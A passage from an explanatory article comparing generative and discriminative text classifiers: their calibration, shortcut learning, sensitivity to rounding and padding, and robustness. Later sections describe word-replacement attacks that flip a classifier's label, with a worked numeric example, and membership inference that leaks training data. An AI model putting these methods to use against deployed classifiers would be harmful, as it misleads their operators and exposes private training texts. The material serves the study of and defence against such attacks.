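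The diffusion model is the most robust in three rows, probably because it was trained to restore texts with missing tokens. The masked model was trained similarly, but with only 15% of tokens hidden, and did much worse. In the image tests, training on noise also gave a discriminative ResNet-50 some of the properties of diffusion classifiers, so exposure to corruption may matter more than whether a classifier models p(x|y).

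On SST-5, a version of SST-2 with five grades of sentiment, the encoder was well calibrated at every training-set size, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. The masked model reached similar calibration only with a lot of data. With little data, the generative model was better calibrated than the label-last model on seven of the nine datasets. Kasa and colleagues recommend encoders when speed matters, because these models need only one pass and work well even when small. They also warn that their findings may not hold under distribution shift.

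### When the writing style is the shortcut

In their 2026 study of shortcuts, Kasa and colleagues tested a shift of this kind outside CivilComments. They had a language model rewrite SST-2 sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the training data, up to 90% of positive sentences were in slang and up to 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English, but in the test data the style was random. At the 90% setting, the generative GPT-2's accuracy on its worst combination of style and sentiment fell to nearly zero, compared with about 27% for BERT.

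Kasa and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure must come from data in which style still predicts sentiment, because a group with zero accuracy would limit overall accuracy to 75% if it made up a quarter of the test set.

The collapse may result from summing the score over tokens. In a perfect model, style would shift the log-odds by log 9, or 2.2, regardless of sentence length, because once the first words reveal the style, further slang is equally likely under both labels and cancels out. A model that attributes each slang word to the label instead of to the preceding words counts the same evidence again at every token. Nobody has tested this explanation, and differences in architecture and pretraining between BERT and GPT-2 could also contribute. The results come from a single random seed, although the gap appeared at every model size.

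### Sensitivity to rounding

Adding up many terms also makes the score sensitive to small numerical errors. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, moved trained classifiers from a GPU at full precision to a CPU using 8-bit integers, without changing the texts or retraining. This changed about 0.3% of the encoder's labels, about 2% of the label-last and masked models' labels, and 5.6% of the generative model's labels, with a worst case of 39%. The label-last and generative models are both built on GPT-2, so the architecture alone cannot explain the gap between them. If rounding shifts each token's log-probability by up to δ, it can shift the difference between two labels' scores by up to 2δ per token, so the possible error grows with the length of the text.

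Kasa and colleagues found a larger effect from padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length. Changing the amount of padding changed about a fifth of the labels predicted by both GPT-2 designs, because it moved the real tokens to new positions. Numbering positions from the first real token in both training and use removed the problem. The effect therefore comes from how these models number positions and is weak evidence about generative classification.

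### Word and character attacks

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by 3%, but must edit text by inserting, deleting or replacing whole characters or tokens. PGD therefore does not apply directly to text, and most attacks search through possible replacements instead. It is also harder to define which changes to a text should leave its label intact. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that changing one character can turn a word into another, and that word-level attacks often fail to preserve the meaning even when they use only similar words.

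Suppose an attacker replaces "gripping" in the earlier example with "tense", which has a probability of 0.003 under "negative" and 0.004 under "positive". The products become 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the classifier now labels the review negative with 60% confidence. An attacker who can see the scores can find such a word by trying candidates one by one. This is easier with an exact likelihood than with deep Bayes, where random draws hide small differences between scores.

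*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-replacement attack that needs no access to the model's weights, and used it successfully against three models, including BERT, on seven tasks. There is little evidence of this kind for generative text classifiers. Yogatama, Min, Kasa and their colleagues did not run such attacks, and their results cannot replace them, because a classifier can withstand random changes and still fail on changes chosen to fool it. Robustness guarantees are also scarce. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certified robustness as comparatively underexplored for large generative models.

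A generative classifier could reject texts with an unusually low p(x), which might catch misspellings and odd synonyms. This defense would probably be less useful against newer attacks that use language models to write fluent altered texts.

Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, attacked generative text classifiers to learn about their training data, not to change their labels. They used membership inference to try to determine whether a particular text was in the training set. Across nine datasets, fully generative classifiers leaked the most membership information. Their raw scores, log p(x, y), include p(x), which tends to be higher for texts the model has trained on. Converting the scores to class probabilities cancels p(x), so Makroo and colleagues advise operators to release only the probabilities. An operator could still use p(x) internally to reject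 suspicious texts, although each rejection would reveal a little about p(x).
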